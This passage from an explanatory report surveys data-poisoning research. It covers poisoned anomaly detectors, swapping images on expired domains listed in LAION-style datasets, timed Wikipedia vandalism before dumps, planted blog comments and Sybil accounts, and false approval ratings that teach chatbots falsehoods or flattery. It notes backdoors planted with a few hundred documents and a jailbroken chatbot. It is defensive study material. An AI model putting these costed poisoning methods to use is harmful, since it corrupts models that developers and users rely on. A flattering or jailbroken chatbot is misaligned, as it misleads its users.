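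The two algorithms were essentially unchanged, so the reversal probably came from the set-up. The first study used the attacks as the plant had recorded them. The later study recreated them by altering stretches of normal data, because the recordings did not include the true sensor values during an attack. This also limited the false signals to changes no larger than the full width of the normal range. The later study dropped the attacks on flow and pressure sensors, one of which had reached more than 20 times the normal maximum. The extra sensors that had blocked poisoning in 2020 no longer did so. For two of the attacks, the later detector modelled the same four signals as the earlier one and still failed.

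Kravchik and colleagues found three changes that made poisoning harder:

- Lowering the alarm threshold made several attacks fail. On SWaT it could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- Longer windows generally forced the attacker to use more poison, and cost 2–4% of the detector's accuracy score.
- Running two detectors with different window lengths raised the poison needed for one artificial attack from 8 sequences or fewer to 62.

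All these experiments used recorded or artificial data, in which the pumps do not react to the false level. In a working plant, the controller receives the same false reading as the detector and acts on it, which changes other readings and may reveal the attack. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues therefore turned to a simulated chemical plant with 20 automatic controllers in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022). The controllers compensated for small and medium false readings, while large ones triggered an immediate safety shutdown. Before trying to hide any attacks through poisoning, the researchers had to search extensively to find four that did damage without being obvious.

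The 2022 study also tested an attacker who is wrong about the detector's design. Poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 configurations against a detector that used a different type of neural network, although it reduced that detector's error on the attack. An attacker who knows the design and can practise on a copy of the detector is much more likely to succeed than one who has to guess.

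### Eleven detectors compared

An attacker may not need to craft poisoned readings if past attacks are archived as normal data, for instance because nobody noticed them or an engineer marked the wrong hours. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on SWaT under three kinds of contamination. They added randomly chosen attack readings to the normal training data, added the attack readings closest to the average normal state, or used no attack readings and put small random errors into some normal ones. The number of readings they added or altered was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. Adding 10% gives a poisoning rate of 9.1%, because the additions enlarge the set.

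The table gives each detector's results on clean data and its largest loss under any contamination. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Basis for judging a reading | Clean F1 | Attacks missed, clean | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Reconstruction of a sequence | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
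| LOF | Density compared with neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| AE | Reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| SVM | Boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Residual from main components | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Histogram of each signal | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
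| CBLOF | Distance to clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| IForest | Ease of isolation by random splits | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The five best detectors on clean data had the five largest losses. Much of the damage occurred at a budget of only 1%. With one random attack reading for every hundred normal ones, F1 fell from 0.848 to about 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF. Each of these three missed more than about 70% of attacks in at least one setting. Attack readings close to the normal average did less harm at small budgets, and random errors in normal readings did very little harm at the one strength tested.

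Poisoning affected the neighbour-based detectors most because only a few training points determine how they classify each reading. KNN measures the distance from a new reading to its fifth-nearest training point. Once the training set contains five similar attack readings, the next reading from that attack has close neighbours and looks normal, even if the set also contains thousands of normal readings. PCA and HBOS summarise the whole training set, so poisoning one reading in a hundred changes them only slightly.

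The test design may exaggerate this difference. For every detector except LSTM-AE, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so the contaminated training set could contain near-copies of test readings, taken moments before or after them. Contamination would probably damage KNN less at a plant facing a new kind of attack. However, the researchers set every alarm threshold using correctly labelled data, which a plant with a contaminated archive may not have.

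Stability is also worth less in a detector that already performs poorly. IForest lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attacks on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and SVM as a compromise between accuracy, robustness and resource use. However, they did not design their contamination to target any particular detector. PCA lost only 0.045 in their test, yet on Abilene an attacker who knew the operator used PCA made it miss six times as many attacks by adding 10% more traffic to a few links.

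## Web content that changes between selection and download

A plant that retrains its detector on fresh readings gives an attacker a new chance to poison the data with every update. An image dataset published as a list of web addresses can also be poisoned, even though its makers finish it only once. The list fixes only the addresses and captions, so whoever controls a website can still change the pictures before they are downloaded.

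In what Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a listed web address after the dataset's makers saw it and before others download it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a short-lived false edit to a site just before somebody copies the site into a dataset. In 2022 and 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured how easily an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker could do this and studied the effects.

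### Expired domains

People rent domain names, usually by the year, and when a holder stops paying, anyone can register the name. Suppose the hobbyist with the parrot photograph lets the domain lapse. The photograph's address stays in the dataset, so a new owner can put any picture there, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive that picture with the hobbyist's caption. The new owner doesn't need to know when those downloads will happen, as long as they keep paying for the name. Criminals already buy lapsed domains for other reasons, such as taking over the email addresses that went with them.

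Carlini and colleagues measured how many pictures an attacker could reach this way. In May and August 2022, they used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, also offered it for sale. This excluded names held by squatters, who tend to ask high prices. They then ranked the buyable domains by pictures per dollar to see what a given budget would buy.

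The table shows seven of these datasets and one, OBELISC, that appeared after the study's first version. The last two columns are minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
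| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | not measured |

Older lists have generally lost more of their domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains collected first to lapse.

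At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M, or 75,000 in COYO-700M. The attacker is limited to images hosted on cheap domains that have lapsed, and can't change their captions.

These prices and percentages are several years old. The 2025 study of CommonPool suggests that listed pictures still disappear quickly, but a missing picture does not always mean its domain is for sale.

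### Are people still downloading these lists?

Buying a domain is useful to an attacker only if people still request its pictures. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset, three that hosted many of its pictures and three chosen at random, and logged the requests for a year from August 2022. Their server answered every picture request with a "not found" error, so nobody received false data. A notice on each domain offered to return it to its previous owner.

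About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading the datasets. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on the six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for those pictures. Most of the visitors who downloaded Conceptual 12M, another of the ten datasets, requested its pictures in the order the dataset lists them. Since that order is random, the match is hard to explain unless they were working from the list.

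By this count, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number was probably higher, because the rules miss anyone who splits a download among several machines. They also miss people who download only part of a large dataset, as many users of LAION-2B-en do. However, the researchers could not tell from the server logs what anyone did with the pictures, so some of these downloads may not have been used to train a model.

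### A simulated attack on CLIP

Controlling a few thousand pictures is dangerous only if that is enough to change a model. In earlier work on models like CLIP, which learn to match pictures with text, researchers had poisoned datasets of 3 million pictures and assumed the attacker could write the captions. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether poisoning would still work on a dataset more than 100 times larger, with captions the attacker could not change.

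The researchers could not change the captions, so they chose ones that already contained the word they wanted. For example, for the category "apple", they found 1,000 pictures on buyable domains with "apple" in the caption and replaced them all with the same unrelated picture. They did this for ten categories in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result.

CLIP training pulls the vector for each picture towards the vector for its caption, so a model trained on one picture 1,000 times with captions about apples learns to place that picture's vector near the one for "apple". When the researchers used the finished model to classify the ten pictures, it gave the attacker's label for six of them.

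They also attacked the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter compares a picture's CLIP vector with the vectors for a list of unsafe concepts and blocks the picture if it is too close to any of them. They took ten harmless pictures and put each in place of 1,000 pictures that LAION had marked as unsafe. They report a success rate of over 90% in the body of the paper but 90% in the appendix, which would be nine of the ten pictures. Someone could use such an attack to make a filter block a rival's product photograph.

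The attack on each target poisoned 1,000 of the 408 million pictures, or 0.00025%. Because training CLIP is expensive, all 20 attacks shared one training run, so the training data contained about 20,000 poisoned pictures in total, or 0.005%.

Ten targets and a single run give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The attack may also be easier to stop than it appears from these results. All 1,000 poisoned copies for a target were the same picture, so a developer who removed duplicates before training would discard most of them. A developer who ran LAION's similarity filter again after the download should also catch many, since the substituted picture does not fit its caption. Carlini and colleagues describe neither step in their experiment. An attacker could evade the duplicate check by varying the pictures, but the similarity filter would be harder to evade because the attack depends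 on that mismatch.

### Wikipedia's predictable snapshots

A vandal can edit almost any Wikipedia page but rarely controls it for long. Half of reverted edits last less than about five minutes. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl the live site and instead offers periodic snapshots, called dumps, which feed many text datasets. To get into a dump, a false edit only has to be on the page when Wikipedia's snapshot program copies that page. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018.

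In 2022 an outsider could work out roughly when that would happen. Snapshots of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several copies of the program ran side by side, each working through its own block of articles in numerical order, and the job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published its progress live. The program's speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next, so each article's turn came after about the same delay:

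expected copy time = start of this snapshot + the article's delay in the previous snapshot

Most predictions were correct to within roughly 30 minutes. The researchers could not check them exactly because Wikimedia did not publish when it copied each article. They had to infer each time from the edits included in the snapshot, and this left about another 30 minutes of uncertainty.

### The 6.5% estimate

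A false edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that an editor removes it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated how often an attacker would avoid both problems:

success rate = average over all articles of (chance that nobody reverts the edit before the latest possible copy time) × (1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copy time, otherwise 0)

The chance of reversion was estimated from 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia, up to June 2022, with reversions identified by words in the editors' comments. About 32% of the reverted edits had lasted more than an hour. With the best choice of timing, the formula gave a success rate of 6.5%.

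The 6.5% figure is more useful as an average chance of success for a single edit, but people often quote it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from US security agencies and their foreign partners, puts that share at "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". The formula assumes one false edit to every article. To reach that share of English Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit more than six million pages in about a day, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would stop that. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%.

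The true chance per edit is probably higher than 6.5%. The formula assumes that the attacker fails in every doubtful case and makes only one attempt per article. It also assumes that somebody eventually reverts every false edit, though some survive for months or years. When the researchers could not tell which edit had been reverted, they assumed it was the most recent one, which makes reversions look faster than they were.

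Two other choices favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the best timing with hindsight, and they measured all reversions, including those in ordinary disputes between editors. Obvious vandalism is probably reverted faster. Making false edits and timing the response might have settled the question, but the researchers considered this unethical and made no edits.

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the copying times are easier to predict. The very low rates for some of them, including Slovak and Slovenian, may only reflect the method, because copying times are harder to infer from few edits and the formula gives a lower success rate when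 they are uncertain. Poisoning a small Wikipedia can also do more damage, since multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

### The search for real attacks

These domains had been available to buy for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had bought them. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed.

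The original images for Conceptual Captions were available for comparison. Among the domains that hosted more than ten of them, only one had a new owner and visibly different images. It belonged to a domain squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more candidates, but neither had changed owner. Their domain records had briefly lapsed, and the websites had saved the same images in a different format.

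LAION-400M was harder to search because its creators had kept only the images' CLIP vectors. By August 2022, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image, for a total of 183 million changed images. The researchers checked a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

This search would probably have found a large, careless attack on either dataset, but it could easily have missed a small one, since the simulated attack needed only 1,000 pictures per target. It could also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, or who altered pictures too subtly for the similarity test to detect. A server can also send false pictures to dataset downloaders and the originals to everyone else. The search covered two of the ten datasets and provides no evidence about later years.

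Carlini and colleagues did not search Wikipedia's snapshots for frontrunning, but bad edits have spread from Wikipedia to other systems. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) describes how Apple's assistant Siri showed users text and images that vandals had put in Donald Trump's article. However, Siri had looked up the article rather than learned its content in training.

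Carlini and colleagues swapped pictures only in their own copy of LAION-400M and poisoned no public dataset. Some later writers still treat the study itself as an attack. For example, the contents list of a 2026 memorandum from the Israeli think tank INSS includes "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among its real-world cases.

### Hash checks on listed pictures

Published hashes prevent split-view poisoning if they date from before the domain changed hands and downloaders check them.

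The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had come out without hashes since they first posted the paper. The reviewers are right that the remedy was already well known. The study's contribution was to show how rarely anyone used it and how little an attack would cost as a result.

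Dataset makers also have a reason to avoid hashes. In Conceptual Captions, a strict hash check would discard about 60% of the pictures still online, far more than any attacker is likely to poison. A face classifier trained on pictures that still matched their hashes recognised the right person in 88% of the changed FaceScrub pictures, so a hash check on that dataset discards mostly good pictures. The classifier's success rate was only 47% on the changed PubFig pictures, many of which were no longer useful. Some had become placeholders, and others had changed size, so that the dataset's coordinates no longer pointed to the face.

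COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Checking downloads against these hashes would keep most of the images that had changed harmlessly. But an attacker can craft a different picture with a matching hash, so the check offers little protection against a deliberate swap.

After the study, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also wrote the img2dataset option that checks these hashes. LAION-400M's makers left the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

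LAION-5B has since changed more than the others. LAION withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Users must state their affiliation and accept conditions to get it. LAION (2024) explains that it computed hashes for the original pictures in early 2023 in response to the poisoning study. It then matched them against child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images to remove the links without opening them. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the new dataset lists each picture's hash beside its address.

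LAION writes that the hashes ensure that no unknown pictures can enter a training set built from the list, but this holds only for developers who check them. The hashes also record the pictures as they were in early 2023, while LAION collected the addresses from web crawls up to September 2022. If somebody bought a domain and swapped its pictures between the crawl and the hashing, the replacements now have valid hashes.

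LAION describes its image hashes as MD5, although Carlini and colleagues list SHA-256. MD5 has a known weakness that lets an attacker create two different pictures with the same hash. This would help an attacker who already controlled a website when LAION computed the hashes and had such a pair ready. Someone who buys a lapsed domain afterward would have to match the hash of an existing picture, and there is no publicly known practical way to do that.

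IC3 recommends that dataset makers also periodically download their own lists again, examine what has changed, and remove or flag it. This could keep many pictures that a strict hash check would reject. For a list of billions, however, most of the checking would have to be automated, and an attacker could try to design pictures that pass it.

### Random order and delayed release

Hashes do not prevent frontrunning, because the false edit is already in the snapshot when the publisher computes the hash. The proposed defences instead force an attacker to keep the edit in place for longer.

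Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a whole day, so that nobody could predict when an article's turn would come. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert an edit, an average that a minority of long-lasting edits pulls up. Carlini and colleagues calculate the share of articles that random order would protect as

1 − average time to reversion / length of the snapshot = 1 − 2.5/24

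or about 90%. An attacker's edit would therefore still succeed about 10% of the time, which is more than the 6.5% they estimated for Wikipedia without any defence. The comparison is misleading, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate. An attacker who placed an edit an hour before the copy would succeed nearly a third of the time, judging by how long reverted edits last, and random order would cut that to a tenth. It would help less if the attacker used several accounts to restore the edit each time someone removed it.

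Delayed release is more thorough. Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. It would have to ignore changes from everyone else, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. Waiting a day would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for five minutes. Neither figure includes false edits that nobody notices. Attackers could also target articles or languages with few active editors, where even a day may not be enough.

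Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the study came out. In January 2026, the foundation decided to publish its snapshots monthly instead of twice a month and to introduce a new kind of export (Wikimedia, 2026). It apparently did so for other reasons, since the notes on the change mention neither random order nor a waiting period. An attacker now gets fewer chances, but a successful edit stays in the newest snapshot for longer.

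The new exports draw on a central table of page versions that Wikimedia updates daily, so the timings from 2022 do not apply to them. Only a new measurement could show whether daily updates make the moment of copying harder to predict or help an attacker by giving every article much the same deadline. The old system still produces one widely used file, the current text of all articles, so the original weakness may remain there.

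The new exports also come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The hashes protect a file only after its release, so they don't prevent frontrunning.

### Web crawls

Common Crawl is exposed to a mixture of both attacks. Someone can buy a lapsed domain that the crawler has visited before and wait for the crawler to return. The next snapshot will then include the new owner's content, and no editor will revert it. The new owner can also add links that lead the crawler to more pages. The buyer of a domain in LAION's list can change only the images, but this attacker also controls the captions and the rest of the text.

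Developers train on filtered selections from a web crawl, and filtering can concentrate the poison. One megabyte of poisoned text is 0.00000025% of a whole crawl. If it survived the filters for CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, it would make up 0.0012% of the English text or 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

Hashes and waiting periods offer little help here because nobody has a trusted original to compare a page with, and legitimate pages change all the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. This would also discard most harmless pictures that appear in only one place. IC3 repeats the suggestion and advises organisations not to use crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

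## False content planted on websites open to the public

An attacker can publish on a website without owning it. Many blogs accept comments from anyone, and a crawler that copies the page usually copies the comments too. Paid labellers and chatbot users can also add to training data through the forms and buttons that developers give them.

### What makes a source adversarial

A source is adversarial if whoever controls it supplies data to change what a model learns, in a way the collector would reject if they knew the purpose. The data doesn't have to be false, because accurate data can also do damage, as the extra traffic on Abilene did. The condition about the collector excludes a software company that publishes accurate manuals in the hope that coding assistants will learn from them.

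The source of a blog comment is the person who wrote it, and the blog only stores it and passes it on. A collector who judges pages by their domain name may therefore trust an attacker's comment because they trust the blog.

A government that spreads false news to sway voters is an adversarial source if it also wants chatbots to repeat the story, but not if it has only human readers in mind, even when the text is identical. A satirist has no such aim, though a model may still learn an invented fact from the joke. Search-engine spammers do try to fool a program, but they usually want a finished system to rank a page higher, which is closer to evasion. If the search engine learns from clicks and a spammer fakes clicks to change later rankings, that is poisoning. A paid labeller who guesses to save work produces bad labels but is not adversarial, because they don't care what the model learns.

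Some website owners object to AI training and send AI crawlers deliberately false text or code. They fit the definition, whether or not their reasons are good. Others run crawler tarpits, which are endless mazes of generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time. These owners may not intend to change a model, but the nonsense on their pages can still end up in a training set.

### One person with many accounts

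Collectors often protect themselves from a bad source by consulting several. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, introduced the term and separated entities, the actual people or machines, from identities, the names they present. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities and each attacker can present *g* of them, it can tolerate only about

φ / *g*

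bad entities. A rating system that works with up to 20% dishonest accounts would fail with little more than 2% dishonest people if each of them ran ten accounts.

Without an authority to verify identities, the only direct way to show that two accounts belong to different entities is to set a task that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the minimum computing power can still pass as ten entities, and if the tests take place at different times, one machine can pass any number of them. Letting accepted accounts vouch for new ones fails once the attacker has enough accounts to do the vouching. Douceur concludes that a large system cannot rule out Sybil attacks without some central authority. Requiring a phone number or a fee makes extra accounts more expensive but does not stop attackers from getting them.

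Some training-data filters rely on how many accounts have approved a source. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the code used to train the language model OLMo 2 came only from GitHub repositories with at least two stars, which are marks of approval that any user can give. An attacker with two spare accounts could meet that requirement. The proposal to accept only captioned pictures that appear on many websites has a similar weakness, because an attacker could post the same picture and caption on many sites.

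### From a planted comment to a training set

A planted comment affects a model only if a crawler copies the page, the comment survives when a program reduces the page to plain text, and the page passes the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would happen. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

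P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Of 181,857 pages scanned from a December 2025 Common Crawl release, 3.4% had signs of known comment systems.

They then took saved copies of such pages and replaced the existing comments with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They ran the pages through Resiliparse, a program that discards menus, code and layout. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

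For the last probability, they used the filters behind Dolma 3, the training corpus of the open language model Olmo 3. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses let 28.8% of the pages through. Language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores quality kept 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. The product is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

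Graf and colleagues give the figure as 0.15% in their introduction and do not explain the difference.

### What the 0.13% measures

The 0.13% is a share of all pages in the crawl sample before filtering, including the 96.6% with no comment section. A comment on a page that the crawler copies has a higher chance of reaching the training set, about 4% (0.719 × 0.055).

Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages an attacker would need to target by dividing the number of poisoned documents wanted by the inclusion probability. For 250 documents, which earlier research found enough to plant a backdoor, this gives about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have nowhere to post, so an attacker who skipped them would need to place only about 6,300 comments, provided that the sites published them and the crawler visited the pages. Choosing only English pages would lower the number further, since the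 language filters would remove few of them.

A single attacker is unlikely to poison the full 0.13%. That would require commenting on every page with a comment section, or about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's August 2026 release.

For comparison, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in the Dolma 3 pool, or 0.067%, come from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. However, the two percentages have different denominators. Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left after filtering and removing duplicates, which cut the web pages from 252.6 billion to under 10 billion.

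Comments would probably be further ahead of Wikipedia edits if both were measured against the same set of documents. If pages with comments survive filtering about as often as other pages, up to 2.4% of the surviving web pages (0.034 × 0.719) could carry a planted comment. The gap is narrower when measured in tokens instead of documents, because a comment of 37.5 words makes up only about 6% of the average web document in the pool, which has about 840 tokens, while a Wikipedia vandal can rewrite a whole article.

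### Why advertisements failed

Advertising networks also let outsiders put content on other people's pages, often without the site owner approving each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's files and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. For these slots, the page contains only a placeholder and a script that auctions the space when a visitor's browser loads the page. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so the auction never happens.

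Some other crawlers do run scripts. When the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one, most ad slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded document that browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading. About 6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two thirds was links suggested by Google, and the rest was stray code. The study excluded sponsored articles and other ads that site owners place directly, which might well survive text extraction.

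### How far the estimate can be trusted

To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on copies of the blogging software WordPress that they ran themselves. A real site may require an account, hold comments for approval, block automated posts, or delete a comment before the crawler arrives. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, and an attacker could use only pages that don't require one, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%.

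The researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones survived the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters judge the whole page, so the page around a short comment probably matters more than the comment's wording. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2% compared with 5.5%.

The estimate also depends on one set of tools. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same web pages through three text extraction programs and then through identical filters. Of all the pages that passed the filters, 61% passed with only one of the three programs.

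In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found even larger differences between filters. They tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates false text and code for website owners to serve to AI crawlers, and from Nepenthes, a tarpit. The table shows how much of the text got through three public pipelines that turn web pages into training data.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
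|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the pipelines more often than ordinary pages did, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the text that the pipelines removed failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. Poison Fountain's code passed a fourth pipeline, for programming data, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code from GitHub. Yet about two thirds of the samples that the researchers checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic.

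Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence from outside the laboratory. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct pages from three sites running such tools. It had also copied pages from the Nepenthes maze in 2025, and the researchers searched the released FineWeb dataset for 36 of them. They found one, or 2.8%, close to the 3.0% they had measured by running archived maze pages through their own copy of the pipeline. One page is thin evidence, but it suggests that this kind of simulation can be roughly right about filtering. The comparison doesn't test whether blogs would publish an attacker's comments.

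The HALFLIFE estimate uses Common Crawl as a proxy for AI companies' private crawlers. Those companies may visit different pages, return more often and apply undisclosed filters, so the true figure for a commercial model could be much higher or lower than 0.13%.

### Remedies for extraction tools and site owners

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the article. Trafilatura, the extraction program behind FineWeb, keeps comments by default but can already leave them out, according to its manual, *With Python*. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists a setting for whether comment sections count as main content. Removing comments also discards useful discussion, and it doesn't filter false content from forums, where users' posts are the main content.

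The researchers also propose giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls so that new comments can be treated with more suspicion. The comparison would flag any new comment under a ten-year-old article, including those posted in good faith.

Site owners could require accounts, limit how quickly people can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Many already have reason to, since their readers dislike spam. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so safer default settings there could protect much of the web at once. These measures would not stop a determined attacker, who could create many fake accounts (a Sybil attack) and use a language model to write thousands of comments that make the same claim in different words.

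### Crowd workers

Developers also buy data from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a classifier that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A developer who paid for human writing would therefore have received some machine-written text, although the workers were trying to finish faster, not to corrupt the data. The estimate is now old and comes from one task that suits language models well. There seems to be no comparable measurement of how often paid workers poison data on purpose.

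A common protection is to have three workers label each picture and accept the majority's answer. This works well against people who guess independently, because their mistakes rarely coincide. A Sybil attacker's accounts all give the same wrong answer. If the attacker controls a share *s* of the accounts and the platform assigns pictures at random, they hold at least two of the three votes on a fraction

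3*s*² − 2*s*³

of the pictures. That is 2.8% when they control a tenth of the accounts and 21.6% when they control three tenths. An attacker who wants to mislabel one particular picture would therefore need many accounts or a lot of luck.

### Ratings from users

Even sincere thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers can mislead a model trained on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict users' approval. Users tended to rate answers at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a chatbot trained directly on these predictions could learn to flatter. The developers instead used the predictions as one extra score when ranking possible answers, which would also limit the effect of dishonest ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users giving feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude tended to rate conversations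 favourably even when the conversations risked undermining their control over their own beliefs or decisions.

It can be impossible to tell a sincere rating from an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user got a chatbot to break its safety rules and then praised the answer. The user may have wanted to influence later training or may have just been pleased.

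*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how users can teach a chatbot false statements by approving its answers, even though they can't write those answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the answer when it picks the false one. Training on that approval makes the model more likely to give the false statement, even when somebody later asks about the subject directly. The random choice matters because the model must sometimes give the false answer for the attacker to approve it, but if it always did, training would change little.

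The researchers simulated this with a small open model and 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. That rate was still 73% when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. Limiting each user to a few ratings would force an attacker to open more accounts, but submitting 100 ratings would not require many accounts.

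Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even with 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits were much easier to teach and appeared in 60% of open coding answers after 200 poisoned ratings. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing habits than to teach it that a new animal exists. They did not test a commercial chatbot, whose developers may discard suspicious ratings before training.

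## How crafted examples change a model

In the chatbot experiment, 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones changed the model's multiple-choice answers. Yet models often learn well from data with a much larger share of mistakes. The effect of errors depends on whether they cancel out or add up.

### Random errors and chosen errors

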